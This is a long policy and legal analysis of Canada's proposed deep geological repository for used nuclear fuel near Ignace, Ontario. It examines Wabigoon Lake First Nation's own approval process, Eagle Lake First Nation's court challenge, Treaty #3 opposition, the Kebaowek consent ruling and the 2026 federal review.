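The Nation bases its process on its own authority to review development in its territory and decide whether to allow it. It does not claim that Parliament or the NWMO granted this authority. It will assess the project against its own concerns and base its decision on safety, respect for the environment and Anishinaabe values. The Nation can also set conditions, require monitoring, order remedies and enforce its requirements, so the process could continue to affect the repository after an approval.

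Anishinaabe law could lead to a different answer from the federal review, even with the same measurements. Suppose tests found no harmful contamination in a lake, but families stopped harvesting wild rice there because they no longer trusted the water. Federal reviewers might treat this as an effect that the NWMO could reduce or compensate for. The Nation could see it as damage to a relationship that its law exists to protect. The NWMO expects that perceptions of the repository may change how people use the land and water around it.

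The Nation has published little about the procedure. Its chapter in the project description gives no stages, deadlines or list of the evidence the NWMO must provide. It also does not specify who will make the final decision, which could be the chief and council, a separate panel, the elders or the members in another referendum. The Nation writes that it may choose to share information but that the design and direction of the process "remain solely" its own.

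*Operationalizing Indigenous Impact Assessment*, a study funded by the federal assessment agency, suggests asking how a community developed its process, whose laws governed each phase, and how far those laws influenced whether the project went ahead. The Nation has said clearly that Anishinaabe law governs its review, but it has said less about how members helped design the process. How far that law influences whether the project goes ahead won't be known until the Nation decides.

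The NWMO has stated in writing that it will accept that decision. In the project description, it told federal regulators that the project will be subject to the Nation's assessment outcomes "as contractually committed". In the accompanying summary, it wrote that it had committed under the hosting agreement "to honour" the process. Because this is an approval process, its outcomes presumably include refusal.

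These statements are good evidence that the commitment exists, because the NWMO made them in a formal filing and the Nation had two chances to comment on drafts of it. They are weaker evidence of how the commitment would work in a dispute. The contract might limit the grounds for refusal, set a deadline, or send disagreements to an arbitrator. The NWMO also writes that it intends to "respect and balance" the Nation's process with its own assessment work, and "balance" is less definite than "honour".

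### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The Nation received a first draft of the project description at the end of January 2025 and another in August. Ignace received its draft only in August. The Nation commented on the description and also wrote the chapter about its own history and decision.

The Nation's process had started by March 2026. In a letter to the chief and council, *Follow-up to July 29, 2025 Correspondence* (2026), the NWMO wrote that it was taking part in both that process and the federal review. Work had also begun to harmonize the Nation's process with the impact statement, the detailed study of effects that the NWMO must prepare for the federal reviewers. The letter gave no date for the Nation's decision.

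Harmonizing the two reviews would let the Nation and the federal reviewers use the same studies where possible. This would save members from answering the same questions twice, and it could bring Anishinaabe concerns into the federal assessment before the NWMO had fixed its methods. But if both reviews depended on studies that the NWMO commissioned, a mistake in those studies could mislead both groups of reviewers. To avoid this, the Nation would need money and expertise to check the important findings itself.

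Much of the evidence about effects on the Nation did not yet exist when the NWMO filed its description. The NWMO acknowledged that its social, economic and health data mainly covered non-Indigenous and municipal communities, and that it could not rule out significant effects on Indigenous peoples. In the March letter, it told the Nation that it expected the risk of lasting harm to be low, but it based that expectation on an initial screening and still has to do the studies that would test it with the Nation. Members therefore voted in 2024 without this information, which is a strong reason for the Nation to keep a second decision for itself.

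### What partnership means in practice

The Nation has been involved in work at the site since before the first borehole, when some of its members helped identify where to drill. In 2021 the NWMO began installing shallow wells to monitor groundwater and stations to detect small earth tremors. It has committed to developing all water-related infrastructure and management plans jointly with the Nation. If the NWMO follows through, the Nation will have some influence over the design as well as a final yes or no.

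The NWMO uses the term Indigenous Knowledge for what Indigenous people know from long experience of a place and from their own traditions. Its use of this knowledge has so far been easiest to see in its work on water. In 2023 it published a commitment to protect water. An internal group then worked with members of the Nation and others to describe how water relates to the repository's barriers, combining Anishinaabe perspectives with conventional science. The NWMO promises to use Indigenous Knowledge in its safety work when the people who hold it give permission. It has published less about whether this knowledge has changed an engineering decision, which would be better evidence of influence than a jointly written presentation.

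The NWMO adopted its Reconciliation Policy through a ceremony in 2019. In Canada, reconciliation refers to repairing the relationship between Indigenous peoples and the rest of the country. The policy commits the NWMO to work with Indigenous peoples, train its staff, and publish an annual implementation plan. The NWMO also publishes an evaluation of its progress. An independent Council of Elders and Youth has helped write the NWMO's policies, but its role is advisory.

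The Nation also receives money. NWO Newswatch reported in March 2025 that members were getting their first "milestone payment" from the NWMO, called an Engagement and Education Payment. The application form gave the amount as $145,000 and required applicants to have been members between 14 October and 16 November 2024, the day the referendum closed. The article does not make clear whether each member would receive that amount. If so, paying all 1,100 members would cost about $160 million, nearly as much as Ignace is due to receive by 2105. If members shared a single payment, each would get about $130.

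Members reportedly qualified for the money by being members during that period, whether or not they voted yes. The public doesn't know whether they would have received it if the Nation had voted no. Readers of Ignace's published contract can compare what the township would get after a yes and after a no, but nobody outside the Nation and the NWMO can do the same for Wabigoon Lake.

The table separates commitments that the NWMO or the press attributes to the contract from commitments the NWMO has made in policies and public statements. The contract might also include some of the second group.

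| Commitment to the Nation | Form | Is the full text public? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the outcome of the Nation's approval process | Contract | No |
| Make payments as the project advances | Contract | No |
| Follow agreed roles in the regulatory process | Contract | No |
| Seek free, prior and informed consent before development | Public pledge | Yes |
| Respect the Nation's sovereignty and aim to follow Anishinaabe values | Public pledge | Yes |
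| Consider Indigenous Knowledge in its work | NWMO policy | Yes |
| Train staff and publish an annual reconciliation plan | NWMO policy | Yes |

The public can therefore read the NWMO's intentions in detail but not the terms most likely to be enforceable. If the NWMO broke its own policy, it would damage its reputation and its relationship with the Nation. Breaking the contract could also lead to a court case or arbitration, depending on terms that only the parties know.

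### The strongest exit point in the process

Ignace had to commit itself before the federal review, but the Nation can wait for the evidence and then decide by its own standards. It can also attach conditions to an approval.

Because the NWMO has chosen only one site, a refusal by Wabigoon Lake is now more powerful. It would leave the NWMO with no chosen site and a legal duty to build a repository somewhere. Having only one site will also put more pressure on the Nation to agree, because by the time it decides, the NWMO will have spent years on the site and Ignace will have come to rely on the payments.

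Ontario Power Generation accepted Saugeen Ojibway Nation's refusal in 2020, which suggests that a promise to respect an Indigenous decision can survive that kind of pressure. The commitment to Wabigoon Lake appears firmer, because the NWMO describes it as contractual.

Confidentiality makes this commitment harder to assess. The Nation may have good reasons for it, such as protecting its negotiating position or information about its members. Members also had a session on the proposed terms, so they could learn about them before voting. But Saugeen Ojibway Nation benefited from a public promise. If the NWMO departed from its contract with Wabigoon Lake in a less obvious way, such as by disputing whether a refusal met the agreed conditions, outsiders could not judge who was right. The two parties could reduce this problem by publishing only the clauses about the approval process and keeping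 the financial terms private.

The Nation's financial interest raises a different doubt. Regulators often get money from the companies they regulate, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission recovers much of its budget through fees, so the NWMO could pay for the Nation's review without making it worthless. But unlike the commission, the Nation receives milestone payments as the project advances, and it will also judge whether the project should continue. Its leaders told members that no benefit could override safety, and they have a strong reason to mean it because their community would live with any mistake. The arrangement would still be more convincing if the Nation received the money for its review in advance, whatever the outcome, and gave the assessment to people who did not negotiate the payments.

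Federal law gives the process its weakest support. The Impact Assessment Act requires reviewers to consider an assessment that an Indigenous governing body has carried out and submitted, but it does not require them to follow a refusal. The cabinet and the nuclear regulator could still approve the project, and the Nation might not win a court challenge.

A federal approval would permit the NWMO to build but would not require it to. If the contract works as the NWMO describes, the NWMO could hold every federal licence it needed and still have no right to go ahead without the Nation's approval. The Nation's power to refuse would depend on its ability to enforce the contract and on Parliament not passing a law to override it.

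The federal government has not said clearly that it would respect a refusal. In June 2026, ministers put the repository forward for possible listing as a project of national interest, as World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) reported. *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026), from an opposition alliance, pointed out that ministers had made two northern transport projects in the same announcement conditional on treaty-based assessments, but had set no such condition for the repository. This may be partly because modern treaties in the North created assessment bodies that federal law already recognizes, while the much older Treaty #3 created none. Ministers could still have promised to wait for the Nation's decision, which would have given its process some of the federal backing it lacks.

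## The nations that were not asked, and what the courts have said about consent

For years, Eagle Lake First Nation asked the NWMO to treat it as a host for the repository, and the NWMO refused. In December 2024, three weeks after the NWMO chose the Revell site, the Nation asked the Federal Court to set that choice aside. No ruling had been reported by mid-November 2026. The Treaty #3 chiefs have opposed the repository, and the Assembly of First Nations wants the NWMO to seek consent from every nation the project affects. Canadian law does not require that. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled, in a case about a different nuclear waste facility, that the nuclear regulator does not have to apply the UN standard of free, prior and informed consent.

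### Eagle Lake's claim to the site

Eagle Lake has about 675 members, just over half of whom live on its reserve near Dryden. It filed its application (file T-3606-24) on 20 December 2024 against the NWMO, the natural resources minister and the Attorney General of Canada. Eagle Lake First Nation's *Notice of Application* (2024) states that the site "falls squarely" within its territory and that its members use the surrounding area to exercise their treaty rights.

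The Nation doesn't claim the land for itself alone. According to the filing, Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake were one nation when Chief Kah-kee-y-ash signed Treaty #3 for both in 1873. He asked for three reserves, two on Wabigoon Lake and one on Eagle Lake. The two communities still share a reserve number. They seem to have separated politically by 1932, when the government's list for annual treaty payments first named a separate chief for Eagle Lake. They never clearly divided their harvesting areas, and many families have members in both communities.

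In a comment to the federal reviewers, Eagle Lake First Nation (2026) accepted that the site is in Wabigoon Lake's territory as well as its own. Eagle Lake's chief, Bernadette Wabange, said that "this fight isn't against our neighbouring First Nation", according to NWO Newswatch's *Eagle Lake has a bone to pick with the NWMO*. But if Eagle Lake wins, the court could cancel a site decision that Wabigoon Lake welcomed. Wabigoon Lake has since become a respondent in the case, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al*.

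The filing is less convincing on distance. It says the Eagle Lake reserve is about 79 kilometres from the site, only marginally farther than Ignace or Wabigoon Lake's reserve, but Ignace is 43 kilometres away and Wabigoon Lake's reserve is 21.

Its comparison with South Bruce is stronger. The NWMO treated both First Nations that make up Saugeen Ojibway Nation as hosts there. According to the filing, one of their reserves was farther from the proposed site than Eagle Lake's is from Revell, and the other was only 10 kilometres closer. The NWMO could answer that those two nations already acted together on nuclear questions, while Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake have separate governments and no joint body. That would explain the different treatment, but it wouldn't show that Eagle Lake has a weaker connection to the land.

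### How the NWMO responded

Eagle Lake and the NWMO met at least ten times between October 2017 and October 2024. For several of those years, the NWMO funded the Nation's research and community meetings through Learn More Agreements, the same kind of contract it had with Wabigoon Lake. Eagle Lake says it told the NWMO throughout that the Nation had to be a host or have an equivalent right to give or withhold consent. It says the NWMO had been refusing this since at least late 2019 without giving reasons or explaining how it chose hosts.

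At the last of these meetings, in Thunder Bay in October 2024, the NWMO promised to follow up on the request, according to the filing. Eagle Lake says it heard nothing more until the NWMO announced the site at the end of November.

The filing's most serious allegation is that the NWMO excluded Eagle Lake because it expected the Nation to say no. Some members had expressed concerns, but Eagle Lake had never held a referendum or taken a formal position on the repository. Its lawyers argue that consent means nothing if the organization seeking it can ask only those likely to agree.

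The filing bases its claim about motive on the sequence of events and cites no document that states the motive. There may have been other reasons, such as the longer distance to Eagle Lake's reserve or the NWMO's own closer working relationship with Wabigoon Lake. The application includes a request for the NWMO's records on the decision, which could help settle the question.

Eagle Lake's complaint is that the NWMO talked to it for seven years without giving it a decision, and the NWMO's public replies have not addressed this directly. After Eagle Lake filed its application, a spokesperson said the organization had "always been open to engaging with any First Nation interested in this project", Stimpson reported in *Eagle Lake First Nation challenges NWMO in court*. She also said the NWMO had chosen the site after technical study and community engagement, and that its hosts were willing and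 informed.

In March 2026 the NWMO wrote to Eagle Lake's chief and council about the comments they had sent to the federal reviewers. NWMO's *Response to Correspondence Regarding the Deep Geological Repository Project* (2026) describes Eagle Lake as "potentially affected" and invites it to help study the project's effects on its rights, on wild rice and on moose. It also offers the Nation a part in planning how to reduce harm and monitor the site, but not a right to refuse the project. According to the letter, Eagle Lake did not respond to a similar invitation in July 2025.

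### What Eagle Lake wants the court to order

Eagle Lake has asked for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, reasonable and fair. The court would not decide whether the repository is safe or a good idea. The Nation wants the court to cancel the site decision and order the NWMO or the government to recognize Eagle Lake as a host, with the same rights as Wabigoon Lake. Alternatively, it wants the court to order the NWMO to engage with it in good faith to obtain its free, prior and informed consent before making any decision about the site.

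The case depends first on whether the Federal Court can review the NWMO's choice of site. The court reviews bodies that exercise federal powers, and under the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act the NWMO is not an agent of the Crown. Eagle Lake argues that Parliament gave the NWMO its task and that the Crown delegated to it parts of the duty to consult in a 2016 memorandum. If the court disagrees, it may never decide who should have been a host.

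If the court reviews the decision, Eagle Lake has several grounds for challenging it, including its argument that the duty to consult already applied when the NWMO chose the site, before the federal review. The site search was also the only stage at which the NWMO and the government offered affected communities a right to refuse, so a nation excluded from it would be consulted later but would have no veto.

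Eagle Lake also relies on the NWMO's promises. The NWMO's 2019 Reconciliation Policy commits it to seeking the free, prior and informed consent of "impacted Indigenous peoples" before it develops a repository. This commitment is broader than the pledge in its 2025 project description, which covers only the people of Wabigoon Lake. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, a public body that promises to follow a certain procedure may have to follow it. Eagle Lake argues that the NWMO's policies and its conduct in South Bruce created such an expectation.

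This argument could give a voluntary promise limited legal force. Canadian courts use the doctrine to enforce fair procedures, not to guarantee a particular result. If Eagle Lake wins on this ground, the court would be more likely to order the NWMO to reconsider under clear criteria than to make the Nation a host.

The timing of the court's ruling matters because the project is continuing in the meantime. In October 2025 Eagle Lake's lawyer, Kate Kempton, asked federal authorities to suspend the review until the court had ruled, according to The Narwhal. The minister referred the request to the Impact Assessment Agency, but the review opened in January 2026 anyway. The Agency then said that only the NWMO could suspend the time limit. Eagle Lake is now taking part in the review "under duress", in its words, because staying out could leave its rights unprotected.

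Kempton argued that judges find it harder to stop a project as more money goes into it. Courts have some discretion over remedies and can consider disruption, though a judge might deny Kempton's claim. Even an impartial judge who stopped the project would be cancelling more completed work in 2027 than in 2025. In January 2026 Kempton said the court had not set a hearing date. Canadian Lawyer's case summary gives a hearing date of 21 August 2025 but also describes the case as ongoing, so that hearing was probably for a procedural step, if it took place at all.

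### Opposition across Treaty #3

Eagle Lake belongs to Grand Council Treaty #3, the political organization of the treaty's Anishinaabe nations. In 2011, elders in the territory declared their opposition to storing nuclear waste there, and the Grand Council still supports that declaration, according to Eagle Lake's filing. In October 2024, the chiefs passed a unanimous resolution opposing the repository, according to a statement by the alliance We the Nuclear Free North reported in Wawa-news' *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository a Betrayal* (2026). Research Money's *Selecting Canada’s nuclear waste disposal site* also mentions a resolution against nuclear waste storage near Ignace.

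The treaty's chiefs voted against the site only weeks before Wabigoon Lake's members chose to enter the next phase. So when the NWMO described its choice as consent-based, it knew, or could easily have known, of the chiefs' opposition. It is unclear whether Wabigoon Lake's leaders took part in the vote, but a chief can vote against a project in an assembly without binding the members of his or her nation.

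The Grand Council has its own written law, Manito Aki Inakonigaawin, usually translated as the Great Earth Law. The Treaty #3 nations adopted it in 1997. It requires developers to obtain the consent of the Anishinaabe Nation in Treaty #3 for projects that could affect the territory, so one community's agreement would not be enough for a project whose effects reach beyond that community.

Wabigoon Lake is running its own approval process, also under Anishinaabe law. Its process and the Grand Council's could produce different answers, and neither the NWMO nor a federal court is well placed to decide which has priority. The NWMO's contract gives weight to Wabigoon Lake's answer, and no known contract does the same for the Grand Council's. Giving weight to one nation's answer may have been a reasonable way to respect its authority over its territory, but it also meant that the NWMO chose, among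 several Indigenous authorities, the one willing to continue.

Grand Chief (Ogichidaa) Francis Kavanaugh wrote an open letter to the prime minister in late June 2026, after ministers had proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest. According to excerpts in Wawa-news, he wrote that "Canada cannot legislate itself out of its constitutional duties to Indigenous peoples" and asked the government to change course, begin meaningful consultation and respect the Grand Council's law. He said he preferred discussion to litigation but that the Grand Council was considering its legal options.

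By early November 2026, nine other First Nations had filed eight court challenges to the same kind of listing for a pipeline, according to NetNewsLedger's *Pacific Link Pipeline Faces Eight Federal Court Challenges from First Nations* (2026).

### The case for asking every affected nation

Days before the NWMO chose the site, the Assembly of First Nations published a report in which it called for consent "from all impacted First Nations". These included nations along the transport routes and in the same watershed, as well as nations whose "rights and responsibilities extend beyond geographic proximity" to the site. The Assembly also wanted the NWMO to obtain their consent before any critical decision about the site. Warren Bernauer, an environmental researcher, and Elysia Petrone, a lawyer from Fort William First Nation, quoted these recommendations in Policy Options in 2025. They argued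 that the federal government should order the NWMO to revisit its decision, and that the review should not begin until all affected nations had consented.

The argument depends on where the risks and burdens would fall. Eagle Lake is about 80 kilometres downstream of the site, according to Bernauer and Petrone. If contamination reached the water, it would spread beyond the boundary of the nation that had agreed to host the repository. People downstream would also receive few of the benefits that might lead a host to accept the risk.

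For people who live along the Wabigoon River, this worry comes from experience. In the 1960s and early 1970s, a mill complex in Dryden released mercury into the river. The mercury poisoned the fish that downstream communities such as Grassy Narrows relied on, and it still affects people's health. In its letter to Eagle Lake, the NWMO acknowledged that this contamination did serious and lasting harm. The repository is a very different facility, but downstream communities have good reason not to accept an upstream town's judgment that the risk is small.

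The case for including nations along the transport routes is similar. Most of the fuel is in southern Ontario, so trucks or trains would have to carry it well over 1,000 kilometres to the site. The NWMO argues in its letter that transport beyond the site is not part of the project and that other federal rules already cover it. It adds that used fuel is solid, so it can't spill, and will travel in containers designed to survive severe accidents. Campaigners quoted in Wawa-news' *Federal Government in Disarray Over Nuclear Waste Project Assessment* (2026) say federal reviewers have since told the NWMO to cover long-distance transport in its impact statement.

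The same question arises for people who aren't Indigenous. Dryden, the nearest city, has no hosting agreement, although it says the NWMO's own assessments predict significant social and economic effects there (nuclear-news, *Canada*, 2026, reprinting an American Nuclear Society article).

### The case for a boundary

Almost any large project affects many people slightly. If a small chance of harm were enough to give a nation a veto, the repository could need the consent of every nation along each possible road and rail route and every nation in two large watersheds.

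If every nation on the list must agree, a project becomes much less likely to go ahead as the list grows. Suppose each nation has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing and decides independently. With two nations, the chance that all agree is 0.9², or 81 per cent. With 20, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, because real decisions aren't independent and neighbouring nations may influence each other in either direction. But a rule requiring every nation's consent could block a project that nearly every affected nation was likely to support.

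The last nation to agree would also have unusual bargaining power. Its refusal would make the others' agreement useless, so it could ask for far more than its share of the burden justifies. A nation that expected this would have a reason to let the others settle first.

One nation's refusal can also leave another with the waste. If a nation on the transport route blocked every shipment, the people of Saugeen Ojibway Nation would go on living beside the used fuel at the Bruce station.

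Affected nations can also disagree with one another. *Near Surface Disposal Facility (NSDF) Judicial Review Appeal & Intervenor Hearings*, by Algonquins of Pikwakanagan First Nation, explains that the nation consented to a disposal facility at Chalk River, a nuclear research site northwest of Ottawa, because it believed the facility would help protect its lands and waters. In return, it received a role in monitoring and planning at the site, among other benefits. Kebaowek First Nation, also Algonquin, opposed the facility. Kebaowek's refusal would be enough to block the facility if every nation had to consent, but not if only one did.

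These are good reasons to limit how many parties can refuse, but they don't justify the limit the NWMO chose. If Eagle Lake's territorial claim is correct, it would qualify under a narrow rule that gave a decision to every First Nation whose territory includes the site. Such a rule might add a few nations with overlapping territories, but it would not include everyone along the highway.

The NWMO wanted a willing host, and it also decided which communities would count as hosts. If it had published its criteria before it knew which nations were likely to agree, or had let an independent body apply them, Eagle Lake would have less reason to suspect that it was left out because it was likely to refuse.

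Affected nations do not all need the same power. A nation whose territory includes the site could decide on the repository itself, while nations along the transport routes could have a binding say over routes, timing and emergency plans. Nations downstream could have the right to monitor the water and order a halt if contamination passed an agreed level. This would give the transport and downstream nations less than the Assembly of First Nations asks for but more than an invitation to comment, and no single one of them could block the whole plan.

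### Kebaowek's challenge at Chalk River

The main recent court case about consent to nuclear waste concerns the research site at Chalk River, whose operator, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, wants to build a mound near the surface for low-level radioactive waste. The regulator, the CNSC, approved construction in January 2024. Kebaowek First Nation challenged the approval in Federal Court the next month, arguing that the CNSC should have judged the consultation by the standards of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

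Kebaowek brought its case under the 2021 act on the Declaration, and the argument centred on Article 29, the Declaration's rule on hazardous materials. The CNSC had replied that, as a body created by statute, it had no power to decide how the Declaration should apply in Canadian law and would follow the existing rules on the duty to consult.

In February 2025, the Federal Court sided with Kebaowek. Justice Blackhawk held that the 2021 act had brought the Declaration into Canadian law, so regulators had to use it when interpreting the duty to consult. Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds that FPIC is Not a Veto* (2025) explains that consent gave Kebaowek a "right to a robust process" but not a veto. *The Intersection of International and Domestic Law in Relation to Consultation* (2025), on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, called the ruling an early contender for the year's most significant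 public law decision.

The court ordered the company and the CNSC to resume consultation, take account of Kebaowek's laws and knowledge, and aim for an agreement by 30 September 2026, according to The Narwhal. This gave Kebaowek more than an opportunity to comment, but if the parties negotiated properly and failed to agree, the regulator could in principle have approved the facility again.

Kebaowek suspended the talks on 24 September, before the deadline, saying it had not received enough money to develop its own legal framework for giving consent. The CNSC denied this, according to nuclear-news.

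### Why the appeal court reversed the ruling

On 16 October 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously restored the CNSC's approval (2026 FCA 174). It also dismissed Kebaowek's own appeal, in which the Nation asked the court to cancel the approval outright. Much of the public analysis comes from law firms with an interest in the area. Cassels, whose analysis appears on Mondaq, represented Canadian Nuclear Laboratories. Torys, which published *Kebaowek* (2026), represents the NWMO against Eagle Lake. JFK Law's *UNDRIP’s Promise Deferred* (2026) criticizes the ruling. The three firms largely agree on what the court decided.

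The court relied mainly on one of the 2021 act's stated aims, which is to provide a framework for implementing the Declaration. Justice Webb reasoned that Canada would not need such a framework if the act had already put the Declaration into effect. The act also has no clause making the Declaration prevail over conflicting laws. When a federal law conflicts with the Declaration, the act requires the government to address the conflict, but the law stays in force in the meantime.

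The act places this obligation on the "Government of Canada", and the court held that the term did not include the CNSC when the commission was deciding whether to approve the facility. The CNSC's mandate covers only nuclear matters, while changing Canadian law to fit the Declaration is a much broader job that requires consultation with Indigenous peoples.

JFK Law objects that this leaves a gap in accountability. The CNSC acts for the Crown when it approves a project, which is why the constitutional duty to consult applies to it. But under the ruling, the CNSC is not part of the government that has to implement the Declaration, so the body that approves the waste facility has no duty to apply the Declaration's rule on waste.

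The court also found that Kebaowek was owed only a low level of consultation. Under existing law, the Crown must consult more deeply when the Indigenous right is stronger and the possible harm is more serious. The court noted that Kebaowek had no title claim covering the site and that the facility would have no new effects on its rights, because the government had taken the land and restricted access in the 1940s. JFK Law points out that the government took it without consultation, so on this reasoning an earlier wrong reduces the consultation a nation is owed today.

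Finally, the court suggested that the Declaration's articles on hazardous waste and project approvals might apply only to land that Indigenous peoples currently own or possess. Unlike other articles, these two do not expressly cover land they traditionally used. The court did not need this point to decide the case and left it open, so later courts don't have to follow it.

The facility still had another legal problem, which concerned a species-at-risk permit. Persaud's *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* explains that earlier in 2026 the same court had ruled against Canadian Nuclear Laboratories and returned the matter to the minister because the reasons for the decision were inadequate. Ordinary rules about how governments must justify their decisions delayed this project more than the consent standard did.

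### What the Supreme Court may settle

Kebaowek has 60 days from the October ruling, or until about 15 December 2026, to ask the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. Its strongest argument may rest on the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion on Indigenous child welfare, in which the court wrote that the 2021 act had incorporated the Declaration "into the country's positive law" (McMillan, *Federal Court Of Appeal Rules Federal UNDRIP Law Does Not Incorporate UNDRIP*, 2026). The Federal Court of Appeal considered this statement but reached the opposite conclusion about the act's immediate effect.

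The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a related case, *Gitxaala v. British Columbia*, probably in 2027. Gitxaala Nation challenged a provincial system that automatically registered mineral claims without consulting the First Nations affected. In December 2025 British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled that the system was inconsistent with the Declaration. The court said the province's own act had brought the Declaration into provincial law with immediate effect.

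In *Gitxaala*, the Supreme Court could decide whether acts of this kind create rights that people can enforce in court now or mainly commit governments to changing their laws later. If it finds that the rights are enforceable now, the October ruling on Chalk River would be hard to defend. Otherwise, nations will have to rely mostly on the duty to consult, contracts and political pressure until governments pass more specific laws.

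But the Supreme Court could decide *Gitxaala* without settling the federal question. British Columbia's Interpretation Act requires courts to read every provincial law as consistent with the Declaration, and federal law has no equivalent. The Federal Court of Appeal relied on this difference when it declined to follow the British Columbia ruling, according to Western Standard's *Federal appeal court singles out clause Eby wrote as the BC difference*. The Supreme Court could rely on it too. The case is also about mineral claims, so the court may not address hazardous waste or whether a nation can veto a project.

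### What this means for the repository

The NWMO's promise to require consent is a matter of policy, and it covers only the chosen hosts. Under current law, other nations must be consulted but have no veto, so Eagle Lake could not stop the repository by rejecting it in a referendum, whatever the margin.

The October ruling also means that the CNSC can license the repository without applying the UN standard of consent. It is less clear whether the federal cabinet can do the same when it decides on the project. The cabinet seems to fit the term "Government of Canada" much better than a nuclear regulator does, and the court did not fully define the term. A First Nation could argue that the cabinet must at least address a conflict between its decision and the Declaration. But under the appeal court's reasoning, that duty might only require the government to work on changing the law over time.

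Treaty #3 nations should be able to claim deeper consultation than Kebaowek received. Chalk River has been a nuclear site closed to the public for about 80 years, while Eagle Lake says its members still use the land around Revell. A repository there would be a new use of the land, and fear of contamination could keep harvesters away even if no radioactive material escaped. The Crown would have to take these effects seriously and might have to change the project to reduce them.

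The court's remark about land that Indigenous peoples currently possess could work against them. The Crown could cite the surrender of title in Treaty #3's written text and argue that the Declaration's rule on hazardous waste doesn't cover the Revell site. Nations that reject that reading of the treaty would disagree, and no court has decided the question for this site.

The ruling weakens Eagle Lake's claim, made in its filing, that the 2021 act incorporated the Declaration's rights into Canadian law, because the Federal Court must now follow the appeal court's contrary view unless the Supreme Court changes it. The Nation can still argue that the NWMO breached the duty to consult or treated it unfairly. If it wins and the court cancels the site decision, the NWMO would have to decide again who the hosts are and give reasons that a judge could examine. If it loses, the NWMO can keep its promise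 of consent to the hosts it chose without having to explain why it left the others out.

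## The federal review of 2026 and the proposal to settle approval in advance

Federal reviewers began assessing the repository in January 2026, and the NWMO expects a decision in about 2030. In June, while the review was in its planning phase, ministers proposed listing the repository under the Building Canada Act, a 2025 law that lets the cabinet commit itself to most federal approvals in advance. Bill C-39, introduced in September, would put the nuclear regulator, the CNSC, in charge of assessing nuclear projects. In early December the bill was still in dispute, and the cabinet had not announced a decision on the listing.

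### The review from January to July

The Impact Assessment Agency published the NWMO's project description on 5 January and allowed 30 days for comments. The description was over 1,200 pages long, according to Wawa-news' *NDP urges government to listen to the public & extend consultation period* (2026), or about 40 pages for each day of the comment period. Alexandre Boulerice, a New Democrat member of Parliament, asked for more time. Art Borups Corners, from one of the small settlements near the site, argued in a comment on the federal registry page *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project* that people in unorganized areas had no municipal staff to interpret such technical documents. It also objected that key agreements were confidential.

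On 18 March the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada decided that the project needed further assessment because it might harm the environment or people's health, social or economic conditions, according to its *Notice of early decision with reasons* (2026). The same day, it referred the assessment to an independent review panel, which will hold hearings and report its findings. The law requires this for every project that involves activities under the nuclear regulator's control, according to the Agency's *Notice of referral to review panel* (2026).

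The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada and the CNSC published draft guidelines for the NWMO's studies in April and took comments for a month. The Agency's *Notice of commencement of an impact assessment* (2026) followed on 3 July, along with the final guidelines and separate plans for public participation, Indigenous engagement, cooperation between governments, and permits. The Agency finished the planning phase in 179 of the 180 days allowed.

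### What the NWMO has to study, and the dispute over transport

The guidelines specify what the NWMO must cover in its impact statement, including species at risk, migratory birds, human health, food security, Indigenous rights, earthquakes and severe weather. The Fort Frances Times' *Guidelines in place to state impacts of nuclear waste site* (2026) reports that the guidelines contain 102 technical considerations and references, and that the period after closure could extend to a million years.

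The NWMO had left long-distance transport out of its project. On 17 March it filed a plain-language summary of how it would keep shipments safe, according to NWMO's *Regulatory process*. But a summary of safety measures does not assess how decades of shipments would affect the communities along a route.

If the campaigners are right, the review will produce evidence about the routes, but the communities along them may not gain any control over them. Reviewers can require a study of transport without treating it as part of the project that needs approval. The government can attach conditions to the shipments if they are part of the project, but otherwise it may have to leave them to the existing transport rules, even if the study finds problems.

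The NWMO expects to prepare the impact statement and its first licence application between 2026 and 2028. It estimates public hearings in 2029, the assessment decision and the licence to prepare the site in 2030, and the start of construction in 2033. The CNSC will make most of its licensing decisions after the cabinet makes its decision, when more is known about the rock.

### The proposal to put the nuclear regulator in charge

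On 8 May 2026 the federal government published *Getting Major Projects Built in Canada*, a discussion paper on faster approvals. It proposed that the CNSC assess the nuclear projects it regulates. The CNSC would also coordinate federal permits and the Crown's consultation with Indigenous peoples, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Nuclear Regulatory Framework Review Process*.

The same day, Theresa McClenaghan, head of the Canadian Environmental Law Association, responded that this "puts the fox in charge of the hen house" (CELA, 2026). In June, Senator Marilou McPhedran objected that the change would apply to assessments already in progress, according to the Senate of Canada's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission* (2026). She and Brennain Lloyd of Northwatch both said the CNSC had never denied a licence.

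That record is hard to interpret, because a regulator that never refuses may be lenient or may send weak applications back until the applicant fixes them or gives up. Either way, the public has no example of the CNSC turning down a major project against the applicant's wishes, so opponents of the repository have little reason to expect a refusal.

The government introduced Bill C-39, the Building Canada Strong Act, on 21 September. Under the bill, the CNSC would write the assessment report and issue its own decision on the project, according to Mondaq's *Accelerating Federal Major Projects*. Under the current law, an independent panel writes the report and the cabinet decides. Mondaq's *New Can-Do CANDU Energy* explains that the bill would also cut the time limit from 600 days to 300, although the CNSC could extend it.

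One argument for this change is that the CNSC assessed nuclear projects before the present system began in 2019 and already has the technical staff. A single reviewer could also examine the environmental and safety evidence together, which would avoid some duplication. The bill is also stricter in one respect, because it would require an assessment for every nuclear project under the CNSC, while the Agency can currently decide that a project doesn't need one (Mondaq's *Bill C-39 Aims To Speed Up Federal Reviews And Project Decisions*).

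But the bill would remove two chances for anyone outside the nuclear regulator to object. An independent panel can criticize a project the regulator accepts, and a cabinet can reject a project that is safe but unacceptable for other reasons. The bill would also leave the decision to the regulator, which the Federal Court of Appeal has excused from applying the UN standard of consent, while the cabinet's own obligations remain unsettled.

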